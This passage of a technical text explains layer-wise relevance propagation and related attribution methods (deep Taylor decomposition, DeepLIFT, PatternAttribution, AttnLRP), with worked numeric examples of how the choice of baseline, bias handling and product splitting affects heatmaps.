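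The relevance that the basic rule gives an input depends on where zero lies on the input's scale. For example, the function f(x) = 2x has no bias, so at x = 3 the rule gives the input a relevance of 6, which is the whole score. If the input is recoded as u = x − 3, the same function becomes f = 2u + 6, with a bias of 6. The input is now 0 and gets a relevance of 0, while the bias accounts for the whole score.

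If we subtract some other amount m, the function becomes 2u + 2m, and the input's relevance is

2u = 2(x − m)

The basic rule therefore measures how far the input is from whichever value is coded as zero. With a weight of 2, a temperature of 3 °C has a relevance of 6. In kelvins, the same temperature is 276.15, so its relevance is 552.3 and the bias has a relevance of −546.3.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, show that the same is possible in any network with biases. Add a constant vector m to every input, and subtract w · m from the bias of each neuron in the first layer, where w is the vector of that neuron's weights:

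w · (x + m) + (b − w · m) = w · x + b

The pre-activations, later activations, score and derivatives all stay the same, but gradient × input now multiplies the derivatives by x + m instead of x. Kindermans and colleagues argue that an explanation should not change under such a shift, a requirement they call input invariance.

Suppose we subtract 1 from x2 in the example network, making it 0. To compensate, h1 needs a bias of −9 and h2 a bias of 1. Under the basic rule, x1 still gets 12, but x2 gets 0 and the biases get −8. A heatmap that leaves out the biases would no longer show any evidence against the class.

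A shift can even produce a heatmap chosen in advance. To give input p the relevance r_p, add

m_p = r_p / (∂f/∂x_p) − x_p

which works wherever the derivative is not zero. In the example network, subtracting 4/3 from x1 and 1 from x2 gives relevances of 4 and 0. These add up to the score, so checking conservation would not reveal the manipulation. Kindermans and colleagues constructed a shift of this kind from a hand-drawn cat, to control the heatmap of one image of a digit.

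They also tested several methods on a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons, trained on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. A second network took the same digits with pixel values shifted by −1, and differed only in its first-layer biases. Both classified 98.3% of the digits correctly. Heatmaps of the plain gradient were identical for the two networks, but those of gradient × input, LRP and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero differed. Integrated gradients gave identical heatmaps when the baseline was a black image, because the value for black moved from 0 to −1 along with the pixels.

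When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkered pattern to the images instead of the same number to every pixel, the pattern appeared in the heatmaps, even with the black baseline. This happened because of their choice of baseline. They defined black as a uniform image with the lowest pixel value in the data, but after the shift, the old black image corresponds to the checkered pattern. With that pattern as the baseline, the heatmap would have stayed the same. Shifting the data does no harm if the baseline shifts with it, but the basic rule keeps the baseline at zero.

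### What zero stands for

After a ReLU, zero is a natural point of comparison because it means the neuron is inactive. In a table of word counts, zero means the word is absent. For pixels, it may mean black or white, depending on the coding. Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalising the data, which cancels constant shifts, but they warn that this does not protect against every transformation. If normalisation subtracts the mean, a pixel at its mean value gets no relevance.

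Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, class LRP and gradient × input as attribution with an implicit baseline. In methods with an explicit baseline, such as integrated gradients, the user chooses the point of comparison. They trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three simple equations with chaotic behaviour. Because they knew the equations, they could calculate the correct explanation of each kind independently of the network. They conclude that the two kinds of attribution are answers to different questions, so one shouldn't treat them as approximations of a single true explanation.

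Their network received standardised inputs, in which zero is the average of the training data. LRP therefore explains a forecast by how far the current state departs from that average. This comparison is sensible for weather, but users should know that the explanation depends on it.

### How much relevance a bias absorbs

If the denominator of the basic rule includes the bias, the bias of neuron j receives (b_j / z_j) R_j. On a ReLU network this equals b_j c_j, where c_j is again the derivative of the score with respect to a_j. Adding up the relevance of all the inputs and biases gives

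f(x) = Σ_p x_p · ∂f/∂x_p + Σ_j b_j c_j

where the second sum runs over the output neuron and every active hidden neuron. The biases' total can be negative or larger than the score. In the example network with x2 recoded, it is −9 × 1 + 1 × 1 = −8, while the score is 4.

Biases can also absorb everything. Consider a network with one hidden neuron, h:

f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

At x1 = x2 = 1, the pre-activation of h is −1 and its activation is 0. The score of 1 comes entirely from the output neuron's bias, so the basic rule assigns 1 to the bias and 0 to each input. Yet setting both inputs to 0 lowers the score to 0. Setting only one to 0 has no effect, because either input is enough to keep the score at 1. The Shapley values, which average each input's effect over the possible orders of removal, are 0.5 for each input.

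The basic rule misses this because it compares h with zero. When both inputs are 0, h's bias gives it an activation of 1, which cancels the output's bias. The inputs raise the score by switching h off. The basic rule assigns h no relevance because its activation is now 0, even though it would have been 1 if both inputs were 0. In a network with biases, setting one layer to zero does not set the next layer to zero, so the rule uses a different point of comparison in each layer.

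One could try to solve the problem by passing the bias's relevance on to the inputs. Suppose h1 in the main example has a bias of 1, so that its contributions are 10 and −9, its pre-activation is 2 and its relevance is also 2. Three common treatments give:

| Treatment of the bias | Message to x1 | Message to x2 | Left with the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as an extra input | 10 | −9 | 1 |
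| Leave it out of the denominator | 20 | −18 | 0 |
| Divide it equally among the inputs | 10.5 | −8.5 | 0 |

Counting the bias as an input leaves part of the score unexplained in terms of pixels, but shows how large that part is. Leaving the bias out of the denominator doubles both messages here. Dividing the bias equally among the inputs, as Bach and colleagues did for linear models, avoids this amplification but gives relevance to inputs with an activation or weight of zero.

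In the network with h, leaving the bias out at the output would require dividing 0 by 0. Dividing the output's bias equally among the hidden neurons would give the whole score to h, the only one. If the layer below then left out its own bias, each input would get 0.5, which happens to match the Shapley values. With more hidden neurons, each would get the same share of the output's bias, even if it had no effect on the score.

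### A root point for each neuron

Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, made the point of comparison explicit. They start from a root point x̃, an input similar to x for which the score is zero, and approximate the score by

f(x) ≈ Σ_p (∂f/∂x_p at x̃) · (x_p − x̃_p)

Each term is the relevance of one pixel. If f detects buildings, a good root point would be the same photograph with just the building blurred. Only the building's pixels would then differ from the root point, so only they would get relevance.

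Finding such a point for a whole network requires a slow search that may fail. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, summarise two further difficulties from the literature. A tiny, meaningless change to the image can greatly change the score, and the gradients of deep networks are noisy. Deep Taylor decomposition avoids the search by finding a separate root point for each neuron, using only the layer below.

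Take an active ReLU neuron j whose relevance equals its activation, so that R_j = z_j. Start from the activations a_i in the layer below and move in some direction v, which has one component v_i for each of them:

ã_i = a_i − t v_i

This lowers the neuron's pre-activation by t · Σ_k v_k w_kj. It reaches zero when

t = z_j / Σ_k v_k w_kj

While the neuron is active, its derivative with respect to a_i is w_ij. The Taylor term for input i is therefore

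w_ij (a_i − ã_i) = w_ij t v_i = (v_i w_ij / Σ_k v_k w_kj) · z_j

and since R_j = z_j, the message is

R_i←j = (v_i w_ij / Σ_k v_k w_kj) · R_j

The shares add up to 1 whatever the direction, so relevance is conserved, with all of the neuron's relevance going to the inputs. The bias affects the distance to the root point but does not appear in the shares.

### Rules as directions

Each choice of v gives a propagation rule. In the table, l_i and u_i are the lowest and highest values that input i can take, and w_ij⁻ is the weight if it is negative and 0 otherwise.

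| Rule | Direction v_i | Share of input i is proportional to |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | a_i | a_i w_ij |
| w²-rule | w_ij | w_ij² |
| z+-rule | a_i if the weight is positive, otherwise 0 | a_i w_ij⁺ |
| γ-rule | (1 + γ) a_i if the weight is positive, otherwise a_i | a_i (w_ij + γ w_ij⁺) |
| z^B-rule | a_i − l_i if the weight is positive, a_i − u_i if it is negative | a_i w_ij − l_i w_ij⁺ − u_i w_ij⁻ |

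The basic rule shrinks all activations towards zero in the same proportion. At zero, only the bias remains, so if the bias is zero or negative, a root point must lie along the way. For this reason, Montavon and colleagues trained their own networks without positive biases. In networks trained by others, they treated each positive bias as an extra neuron that takes a share of the relevance.

The w²-rule moves in the direction in which the pre-activation falls fastest, so it finds the nearest root point. That point may contain negative values, which a ReLU layer cannot produce. The z+-rule avoids this by reducing only the activations that have positive weights. The γ-rule reduces all activations, but reduces those with positive weights 1 + γ times as fast.

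The z^B-rule is for inputs with known limits, such as pixels. It moves each pixel towards its lowest value if its weight is positive and towards its highest value if its weight is negative. Setting every pixel to that limit gives the lowest pre-activation that any permitted image can produce.

The flat rule, which many LRP programs also offer for the first layer, gives each of a neuron's n inputs the same share, R_j / n. It is easier to understand as deliberate smoothing, which shows where a neuron's inputs are but not what they contributed, than as a move in the direction v_i = 1/w_ij. That direction exists only if no weight is zero, and it moves an input further the closer its weight is to zero.

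In the lower layer of the example network, the w²-rule divides the relevance of h1 in the proportion 5² to (−9)², or 25 to 81. It divides the relevance of h2 equally, because both weights are 1. The inputs get

- x1: 25/106 × 1 + 1/2 × 3 = 1.74
- x2: 81/106 × 1 + 1/2 × 3 = 2.26

For the z^B-rule, suppose both inputs can range from 0 to 3. At h1, x1 is 2 above its lower limit and x2 is 2 below its upper limit, so the shares are in the proportion 5 × 2 = 10 to −9 × (−2) = 18. At h2, where both weights are positive, they are 2 to 1:

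- x1: 10/28 × 1 + 2/3 × 3 = 2.36
- x2: 18/28 × 1 + 1/3 × 3 = 1.64

The next table compares the rules, with the output layer always using the basic rule:

| Rule | Root point for h1 | Messages from h1 | Relevance of x1 and x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | (0, 0) | 10 and −9 | 12 and −8 |
| γ-rule, γ = 0.25 | (1.29, 0.71) | 3.57 and −2.57 | 5.57 and −1.57 |
| z+-rule | (1.8, 1) | 1 and 0 | 3 and 1 |
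| Flat rule | (1.9, 1.06) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 and 2 |
| z^B-rule | (1.93, 1.07) | 0.36 and 0.64 | 2.36 and 1.64 |
| w²-rule | (1.95, 1.08) | 0.24 and 0.76 | 1.74 and 2.26 |

The root points also explain why the basic rule's messages are large. A message is the weight times the distance that the input moves. The basic rule shrinks x1 and x2 together, so their effects on h1 almost cancel and both inputs have to reach zero before h1 switches off. The w²-rule switches h1 off by moving x1 down by only 0.05 and x2 up by 0.08.

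Positive relevance also has a different meaning under the w²- and z^B-rules. Under both, h1 sends x2 a positive message although the weight is −9, because x2 is lower than at the root point and its lower value raises h1. Similarly, a dark pixel can be evidence for a class because it is not bright.

Montavon and colleagues call a heatmap consistent if it conserves the score and contains no negative values. The w²-, z+- and z^B-rules meet this condition on the networks for which they derived them. But using this condition means assuming that the image contains no evidence against the class. In the example, setting x2 to 0 would raise the score by 8, which no consistent heatmap can show.

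### Why pixels need their own rule

Under the basic rule, the z+-rule and the γ-rule, a pixel with the value 0 gets no relevance, even where a blank area matters to the prediction. Zero has no special role under the w²-rule, which ignores the pixel's value, or under the z^B-rule, which measures that value from the lowest and highest values a pixel can take.

Shifting the data therefore doesn't change the inputs' shares, as long as the limits shift too. If we subtract 1 from x2, its limits become −1 and 2, and the z^B-rule still gives 2.36 and 1.64. But this depends on how the program handles biases. After the shift, h2 has a positive bias of 1. If the bias counts as an extra neuron, it receives a quarter of h2's relevance, and the inputs get only 1.86 and 1.39.

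Montavon and colleagues tested the w²-rule and the z^B-rule on a network that detected whether an image contained a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. Pixel values ranged from −0.5 to 1.5. Both rules placed most of the relevance on the digit to be detected. Both produced blurred heatmaps, but the z^B-rule's lined up well with the digit, while the w²-rule's did not line up perfectly. This difference would be expected because the w²-rule divides a neuron's relevance in the same way for every image, so the image affects the result only through the relevance that arrives from the layer above. The flat rule has the same limitation and also ignores the weights.

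For large image classifiers, Montavon and colleagues used the z^B-rule in the first layer and the z+-rule in all the others, where activations cannot be negative. They compared the resulting heatmaps by eye with those from the older αβ- and ε-rules. The new rules needed no tuning, and their heatmaps varied less between networks. But the older rules' heatmaps were sharper and tended to give less relevance to irrelevant parts of the image, an advantage that the researchers could not explain.

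### Does the derivation hold in a deep network?

The derivation is sound for a single ReLU neuron whose relevance equals its activation. In a deep network, the relevance of a hidden neuron also depends on the layers above. Montavon and colleagues therefore assume that

R_j = a_j c_j

where c_j is positive and roughly constant. They argue that when the layer above uses the z+-rule, c_j depends only weakly on the activations below. Sixt and Landgraf reply that no single constant can hold for all inputs, because a different input can produce a completely different output. It can be constant only near the input, which makes the location of the root point crucial.

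A ReLU network divides its input space into linear regions. The gradient is constant within each region and usually changes at the border. A first-order Taylor expansion is exact only if the root point lies in the same region as the input, or on its edge. Otherwise, the gradient at the root point can be entirely different, and the error has no limit. Sixt and Landgraf prove that working layer by layer does not enlarge the permitted area, because the root points of a layer must still lie within one linear region of the network above it. This area may be very small, since the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, and the propagation rules do not ensure that root points stay inside it.

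Sixt and Landgraf checked how often root points fall outside the input's linear region. They took a three-layer network with ten inputs, ten neurons per layer, random weights and no positive biases, and compared the gradient at each root point with the gradient at the input for 1,000 random inputs. Two points in the same region must have the same gradient, so the theory requires the gradients to match every time. With the γ-rule at γ = 1, they matched in 38.70% of cases, and every other rule tested also fell short of 100%. For 13.85% of the γ-rule's root points, the network's output was the same as for the original input, so comparing the root point with the input cannot explain the output.

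The network was tiny and untrained, but one counterexample is enough to show that the rules do not generally follow from Taylor's theorem. The experiment does not measure how much this degrades the heatmaps.

Sixt and Landgraf also object to the role of negative biases. If a neuron has a bias of −1, its output and gradient are both 0 at an input of zero, which makes zero useless as a root point. This is correct, but the rule for a single neuron still holds because Montavon and colleagues use the nearest root point on the line from the input to zero. At that point the neuron is about to switch off, and the derivation uses the gradient from the active side.

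### How many explanations the root points permit

Even within the right region, someone still has to choose the root point. Sixt and Landgraf prove that the result depends on whether the root points move with the input. If they stay fixed under small changes to the input, the whole layer-by-layer calculation reduces to the gradient multiplied by the difference between the input and its root point, x − x̃, plus any relevance at the root point itself. In this case, deep Taylor decomposition inherits the gradient's noise, although it was supposed to be more stable than the gradient.

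If the root points move with the input, the relevance also depends on how they move. The theory does not restrict this movement, so a suitable choice of root points can justify almost any heatmap.

Even for the single neuron h1, any two messages that add up to 1 correspond to some root point. For example, the root point (−18, −10), where the pre-activation is −90 + 90 = 0, gives messages of 100 and −99. Requiring both inputs to stay between 0 and 3 rules this out, but still permits every split from 10 and −9 to −5 and 6. Also forbidding negative messages still leaves every split from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1.

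Choosing the nearest root point gives a single answer, the w²-rule, but which point is nearest depends on the units. If x1 were measured in units one tenth as large, its value would be 20 and its weight 0.5, and its share of h1's relevance would fall from 24% to 0.3%. Shapley values follow uniquely from four axioms, and Sixt and Landgraf point out that deep Taylor decomposition has no comparable foundation.

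They considered smooth activation functions as a solution because these have no linear regions. However, the expansion would then need higher derivatives, and each further layer would add another order.

*Effective Optimization of Root Selection Towards Improved Explanation of Deep Classifiers* (2024) acknowledges that root points can lie outside the region where the network is linear, and proposes to optimise their selection. This addresses the careless choice of root points, but optimisation also requires a criterion for comparing them, which Taylor's theorem does not supply.

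Another possible defence is that the rules work in practice, whatever their derivation. Arras and colleagues found that z+ heatmaps highlighted the right objects when a network answered questions about pictures of simple shapes. Sixt and Landgraf trained a similar network, which answered 93.47% of the questions correctly, and compared 1,000 heatmaps. The heatmap highlighted different objects when they changed the question, but did not visibly change when they asked for an explanation of a wrong answer.

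They trace this to the network's design, which combines the question with the image features before the final layers, so the activations at the relevant objects are already stronger by then. The z+-rule highlights those objects without using the later layers that choose the answer. The heatmaps can locate the objects a question is about, but they do not explain why the network gave one answer rather than another.

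### DeepLIFT: one reference for the whole network

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues developed, lets the user choose a reference input and runs it through the network as well. Every neuron then has a reference activation a_i⁰ and a reference pre-activation z_j⁰. The method's Rescale rule divides relevance according to the differences from these values:

R_i←j = (a_i − a_i⁰) w_ij / (z_j − z_j⁰) · R_j

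This is the basic rule with differences in place of activations. The bias is the same for x and x⁰, so it cancels. The output neuron starts with relevance f(x) − f(x⁰), and the relevances of the inputs add up to this amount.

In the network f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), take both inputs at 0 as the reference. The neuron h then has a reference activation of 1, and the reference score is 0, so there is a difference of 1 to explain. All of it goes to h:

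(0 − 1) × (−1) / (1 − 0) × 1 = 1

The pre-activation of h has changed from 1 to −1, and each input caused half of the change:

(1 − 0) × (−1) / (−1 − 1) × 1 = 0.5

DeepLIFT gives each input 0.5, whereas the basic rule gave both 0. DeepLIFT measures how far h is from its activation at the reference, so it counts h's drop from 1 to 0.

The main example has no biases, so an all-zero input gives every neuron an activation of 0. With that input as the reference, the Rescale rule is the same as the basic rule and gives 12 and −8, so it corrects the treatment of biases but not the large messages caused by cancellation. With a reference of (1, 1), the reference score is 2. Then x1 gets a relevance of 2, and x2 gets 0 because it equals its reference value.

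The user has to assume that the reference represents the absence of whatever needs explaining, and that the network behaves sensibly there. A black image, for example, may be unlike anything in the training data. The Rescale rule also assumes that each input's share of the change in a neuron's output equals its share of the change in the pre-activation. This ignores the order in which the inputs change, so an input's relevance can still be far larger than the effect of removing it. If the pre-activation equals its reference value, the formula divides by zero, and programs usually use the neuron's derivative instead.

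In return, readers can inspect the comparison. Shifting the data and the reference together leaves the differences and the heatmap unchanged.

### PatternAttribution: learning the direction from data

PatternAttribution chooses the direction of the root point by looking at how the data vary. The reason for doing so is that a weight may serve only to remove noise. Suppose a neuron's two inputs are

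x1 = y + d and x2 = d

where y is the signal it should detect and d is a disturbance unrelated to y. Weights of 1 and −1 recover y exactly. If y = 2 and d = 10, the inputs are 12 and 10, and the basic rule gives them 12 and −10. But x2 contains no signal at all. Its weight is there to subtract the disturbance from x1.

For a linear neuron, the method estimates the signal's direction from the covariance of each input with the neuron's output y. Kindermans and colleagues give the formula as

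a = cov[x, y] / (w · cov[x, y])

The division ensures that w · a = 1. In the example, x1 varies with y and x2 does not, so a = (1, 0). The root point is

x⁰ = x − a (w · x) = (12, 10) − (1, 0) × 2 = (10, 10)

which contains only the disturbance. With a as the direction v, the message to input i is w_i a_i times the neuron's relevance. Here x1 gets 2 and x2 gets 0. For ReLU neurons, a similar formula uses averages over the cases in which the neuron is active.

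Adding a constant to the data doesn't change a covariance, so the shifts described above don't affect PatternAttribution. In the tests by Kindermans and colleagues, its heatmaps stayed the same even with the checkered pattern, for which integrated gradients failed with every baseline they tried. Some of the same researchers had developed PatternAttribution, and it meets the requirement by design, so this result doesn't show that its heatmaps are more accurate in other respects.

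The method needs representative training data as well as the trained network. It also assumes that the disturbance is uncorrelated with the neuron's output and that one fixed direction describes the signal for every input. If the disturbance tends to occur with the signal, as snow does with huskies, the covariance includes it in the signal. Because w_i a_i is fixed after training, a neuron divides its relevance in the same proportions for every image, as it does under the w²-rule.

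A better reference also does not guarantee that the heatmap depends on the whole network. Sixt and colleagues found that the explanations from some methods, including PatternAttribution, do not depend on the parameters of later layers.

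## When activations multiply each other: gates, normalisation and attention

The rules so far all divide up a weighted sum, in which each activation is multiplied by a fixed weight, one that is the same for every input. Many networks also multiply one activation by another, or divide an activation by a number computed from its neighbours. Transformers, the networks behind current language models and many image classifiers, do both in every layer. "Activation times weight" has no direct meaning in these operations because they involve no fixed weight.

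### Two factors, one product

When a neuron multiplies two activations, the basic rule doesn't determine which one to treat as the weight. For example, if the output is y = ab, with a = 2 and b = 3, the rule attributes the whole 6 to whichever activation is not treated as the weight.

Gradient × input credits each factor in a product with the whole output. If y = ab, with a = 2 and b = 3, the output is 6. The derivative of y is 3 with respect to a and 2 with respect to b, so a gets 2 × 3 = 6 and b gets 3 × 2 = 6. Together they get 12, which is double the output.

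Euler's theorem, which explained why gradient × input conserves the score of a ReLU network without biases, also explains the doubling. If multiplying all inputs by t multiplies the output by t^k, then

Σ_p x_p · ∂f/∂x_p = k · f(x)

For a ReLU network without biases, k is 1. For a product of two activations, k is 2, because doubling both factors quadruples the product.

There are two common ways to restore the total. One treats a factor as if it were a fixed weight and gives all the relevance to the other. The other gives each factor half:

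| Treatment | Relevance of a | Relevance of b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Hold b fixed | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Hold a fixed | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Split in half | 3 | 3 | 6 |

These treatments make different comparisons. Holding b fixed is equivalent to choosing the root point (0, 3), where a is missing and b keeps its value. Shapley values give 3 and 3 if zero means absence, because removing one factor lowers the product by 6 if the other is still present and by nothing if the other has already been removed, which averages to 3. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same split, but no root point does.

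In some networks the two factors have different roles. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes a text one word at a time and stores information about earlier words in a memory. Its gates are neurons whose outputs, between 0 and 1, multiply a signal to control how much of it enters or leaves the memory. Arras and colleagues gave all the relevance to the signal when they explained recurrent sentiment classifiers in 2017, and in 2019 they justified this choice theoretically for LSTMs. According to *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022), this approach also performed better in tests than gradient-based methods, including gradient × input.

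The drawback is that an input gets no relevance if it acts only through a gate. Suppose one word supplies a signal of 2, and another word sets the gate to 0.9 or 0.1. The output is 1.8 or 0.2 depending on the second word, but that word's relevance is zero in both cases.

Splitting the relevance in half would give an open gate a relevance of 0.9, which then has to pass back through the gate's logistic sigmoid. Because the sigmoid is not zero when its input is zero, the messages in the layer below can become very large.

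### Why relevance vanishes in a normalised layer

Normalisation causes the opposite error. Take the vector (3, 4), which has length 5, and divide it by its length to get (0.6, 0.8). The first output is x1/√(x1² + x2²). Its derivative is 16/125 = 0.128 with respect to x1 and −12/125 = −0.096 with respect to x2. Gradient × input therefore gives

- x1: 3 × 0.128 = 0.384
- x2: 4 × (−0.096) = −0.384

The output is 0.6, but the relevances add up to zero. Multiplying the inputs by t leaves the output unchanged. For example, the vector (6, 8) also normalises to (0.6, 0.8). So k is 0 in Euler's theorem, and the products must sum to zero.

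Transformers use a variant called LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of a group of activations and divides by their standard deviation. Ali and colleagues calculated how much of the total relevance gradient × input carries back through this step:

Σ_i R(x_i) = δ / (δ + Var[x]) · Σ_i R(y_i)

Here the x_i are the activations before LayerNorm, the y_i are those after it, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With δ = 0.00001 and a variance of 1, about 0.001% of the total relevance remains. The individual relevances can still be large, as in the example, but they almost entirely cancel out.

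How much of the network this affects depends on where LayerNorm sits. All the relevance passes through LayerNorm if it comes after a skip connection, but if it is inside the branch that the skip connection bypasses, the relevance on the skip connection bypasses it too. In one of Ali and colleagues' transformers, which classified handwritten digits, the sum of the gradient × input relevances was almost anticorrelated with the score it was supposed to explain.

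They fix this by treating the normaliser as a constant. In the example, the length stays at 5, so the first output becomes x1/5, a weighted sum with weights 0.2 and 0. The basic rule then gives 0.6 to x1 and 0 to x2, which conserves the output. But this ignores the real effect of x2 on the first output, which would rise from 0.6 to 1 if x2 were set to 0.

The repair needs little programming. Neural network libraries have a command, usually called "detach", that makes the backward pass treat a number as a constant. Ali and colleagues apply it to the normaliser and then run ordinary gradient × input. This takes no longer than before and is usually faster.

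Even with the standard deviation held fixed, subtracting the mean can bring back the problem of cancelling contributions. LayerNorm turns (3, 4) into (−1, 1), because the mean is 3.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. With the standard deviation fixed at 0.5, the first output is x1 − x2, so x1 contributes 3 and x2 contributes −4. If that output has a relevance of 1, the inputs get −3 and 4. For the vector (103, 104), which LayerNorm also turns into (−1, 1), they would get −103 and 104.

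Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) introduced AttnLRP, a set of rules for transformers that avoids this. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) describes AttnLRP as using an identity rule for LayerNorm, in which each output passes its relevance unchanged to the input in the same position. This conserves relevance without amplifying it, but ignores how the activations affect one another through the mean.

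### How attention works

A transformer divides its input into tokens, which are pieces of words or patches of an image, and represents each one by a vector. An attention layer lets each token collect information from the others. It multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. To update one token, it compares that token's query q with the key k_i of every token i:

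Z_i = q · k_i / √d

where d is the number of components in a key. A softmax then turns these scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1:

A_i = exp(Z_i) / Σ_k exp(Z_k)

The output is the weighted average of the values V_i:

o = Σ_i A_i V_i

Attention weights are activations, despite their name, because they depend on the input. An attention layer therefore multiplies activations together twice. It multiplies queries by keys, normalises the results to get the attention weights, and then multiplies those weights by the values.

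Suppose two tokens have scores of 1.10 and 0, which give attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If each value is a single number, 4 for the first token and 8 for the second, the output is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 5. Let the relevance of the output also be 5.

### Sending relevance through the values only

Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights as constants, as they do the normaliser. The output is then a weighted sum of the values, and the basic rule assigns a relevance of 3 to the first token's value, 2 to the second's, and none to the queries and keys. Later papers call this method CP-LRP, after the "conservative propagation" in the paper's title.

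Gradient × input also assigns 3 and 2 to the values, but it adds relevance for the queries and keys. Ali and colleagues show that this added relevance is twice the covariance between the attention scores and the values, multiplied by the derivative of the network's score with respect to the output. The covariance appears because changing an attention score shifts attention between tokens, which matters only if their values differ. It is doubled because the queries and keys each receive the full amount. In the example, the covariance is −0.82, so the total is 5 − 1.65 = 3.35 instead of 5.

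To test the two repairs, Ali and colleagues started from a text of placeholder tokens and restored the original tokens from most to least relevant. They measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, which should rise quickly. In a second test, they removed tokens from least to most relevant, and measured the squared change in the output, which should stay small. The table gives the results for two collections of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB:

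| Held fixed | Restoring, SST-2 | Restoring, IMDB | Removing, SST-2 | Removing, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (gradient × input) | 0.847 | 0.920 | 2.10 | 0.87 |
| Attention weights | 0.855 | 0.911 | 2.02 | 0.77 |
| Normaliser | 0.907 | 0.935 | 1.78 | 0.69 |
| Both | 0.908 | 0.939 | 1.56 | 0.65 |

Holding both the attention weights and the normaliser fixed gave the best result in both tests on all nine datasets, which included tweets, dialogue, digits and molecules. Most of the improvement came from fixing the normaliser. Fixing only the attention weights made the IMDB result slightly worse in the first test, though it helped more in the second.

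The experiments did not correct another source of error. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that early implementations used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks, not in the transformer's other main component, the multilayer perceptron. Its activation function is often GELU, for which gradient × input and the basic rule give different results. The paper uses the identity rule there, passing a neuron's relevance unchanged from its activation to its pre-activation, as the basic rule does implicitly.

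### AttnLRP's rules for products and softmax

CP-LRP explains which information the layer collected, but not why it attended to those tokens. Achtibat and colleagues criticised it for ignoring the attention weights, as You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recount in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*. AttnLRP instead splits the relevance of each product in half. For the output o, with relevance R_o, the attention weight and the value of token i each get

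R(A_i) = R(V_i) = A_i V_i / (2o) · R_o

apart from a small stabiliser in the denominator. When values have several components, the relevance of an attention weight is the sum over all of them. The relevance of the attention weights then passes through the softmax to the scores:

R(Z_i) = Z_i · (R(A_i) − A_i · Σ_k R(A_k))

Finally, each score passes half of its relevance to the query and half to the key.

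The softmax rule follows from a linear approximation. The derivative of A_k with respect to Z_i is A_k(1 − A_i) if i and k are the same token, and −A_k A_i otherwise. Multiplying this derivative by Z_i gives the contribution of score i to attention weight k. Dividing that contribution by A_k, as in the basic rule, and multiplying by R(A_k) gives the message from A_k to Z_i. Summing these messages over k gives the formula. This calculation is gradient × input for a softmax, so AttnLRP differs from gradient × input at attention mainly in halving the relevance at each product.

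In the example, the attention weights have relevances of 1.5 and 1, and so do the values. The first score gets 1.10 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 2.5) = −0.41, and the second gets 0 because the score is 0. The negative sign makes sense because the first token's value is below the weighted average of 5, so attending more to it lowers the output. If both scores were zero, each token would have an attention weight of 0.5 and the output would be 6.

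| Method | Relevance of the values | Relevance of queries and keys | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 5 | −1.65 | 3.35 |
| CP-LRP | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| AttnLRP | 2.5 | −0.41 | 2.09 |

When AttnLRP propagates a relevance of 2.5 back through the softmax, −0.41 comes out. You et al. write that AttnLRP's rules conserve relevance locally, while Nishankar et al. write that the softmax rule does not. The two claims differ in how they treat the constant term in the linear approximation of the softmax. When all scores are zero, the attention weights are equal and nonzero, so much of each weight comes from this constant rather than from the scores. The constant absorbs the missing 2.91 if it is counted as a bias, but that relevance is lost if only the tokens count. In an experiment by Nishankar et al., 0.29 of the relevance remained with the softmax rule, compared with 0.82 when relevance passed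 only through the values.

The rule's results also depend on where zero lies on the scale of the scores, much as the basic rule's results do for inputs. Adding 100 to both scores changes neither the attention weights nor the output, but the relevances of the scores become 101.10 × (−0.375) = −37.9 and 100 × 0.375 = 37.5. Their sum is still −0.41, but the individual values are much larger. A real network can contain such a shift, because a bias added to every key changes all the scores for a given query by the same amount. CP-LRP avoids this problem because it passes no relevance to the scores.

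Despite these problems, AttnLRP has become a common starting point. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026), for example, uses its rules to calculate the relevance of individual tokens in multimodal language models.

### The order of multiplication

Splitting products in half has a further weakness, which You and colleagues proved with three numbers. Let y = abc, with a = 2, b = 3 and c = 4, so that y = 24. A program can calculate this in two ways:

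| Calculation | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| (ab)c | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| a(bc) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

In the first case, c and the product ab get 12 each, and a and b share the 12 that belongs to ab. In the second, a gets 12, and b and c share the other 12. The function and its derivatives are the same in both cases, but the relevances of a and c are swapped, so the half split lacks implementation invariance. In both cases, removing any one factor lowers the output by 24, and the Shapley values are 8 each.

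The same regrouping is possible in linear attention, a variant without softmax that multiplies the queries, keys and values directly. One can multiply the queries by the keys first, or the keys by the values. You et al. built both versions with the same weights, and they classified digits in 14 by 14 pixel images with 85% accuracy. Although the two versions computed the same function, their AttnLRP heatmaps had a correlation of 0.79. Integrated gradients gave identical heatmaps for both.

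In standard attention, the softmax separates the two products, so they cannot be regrouped this way. You et al. infer only that other rearrangements may cause similar differences. They suggest treating larger parts of an attention block as one unit, much as tools for convolutional networks merge batch normalisation with the neighbouring linear layer. For a product of three factors, a single step could give each factor a third of the relevance, but they have not developed such a rule for attention.

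### Comparison with leaving tokens out

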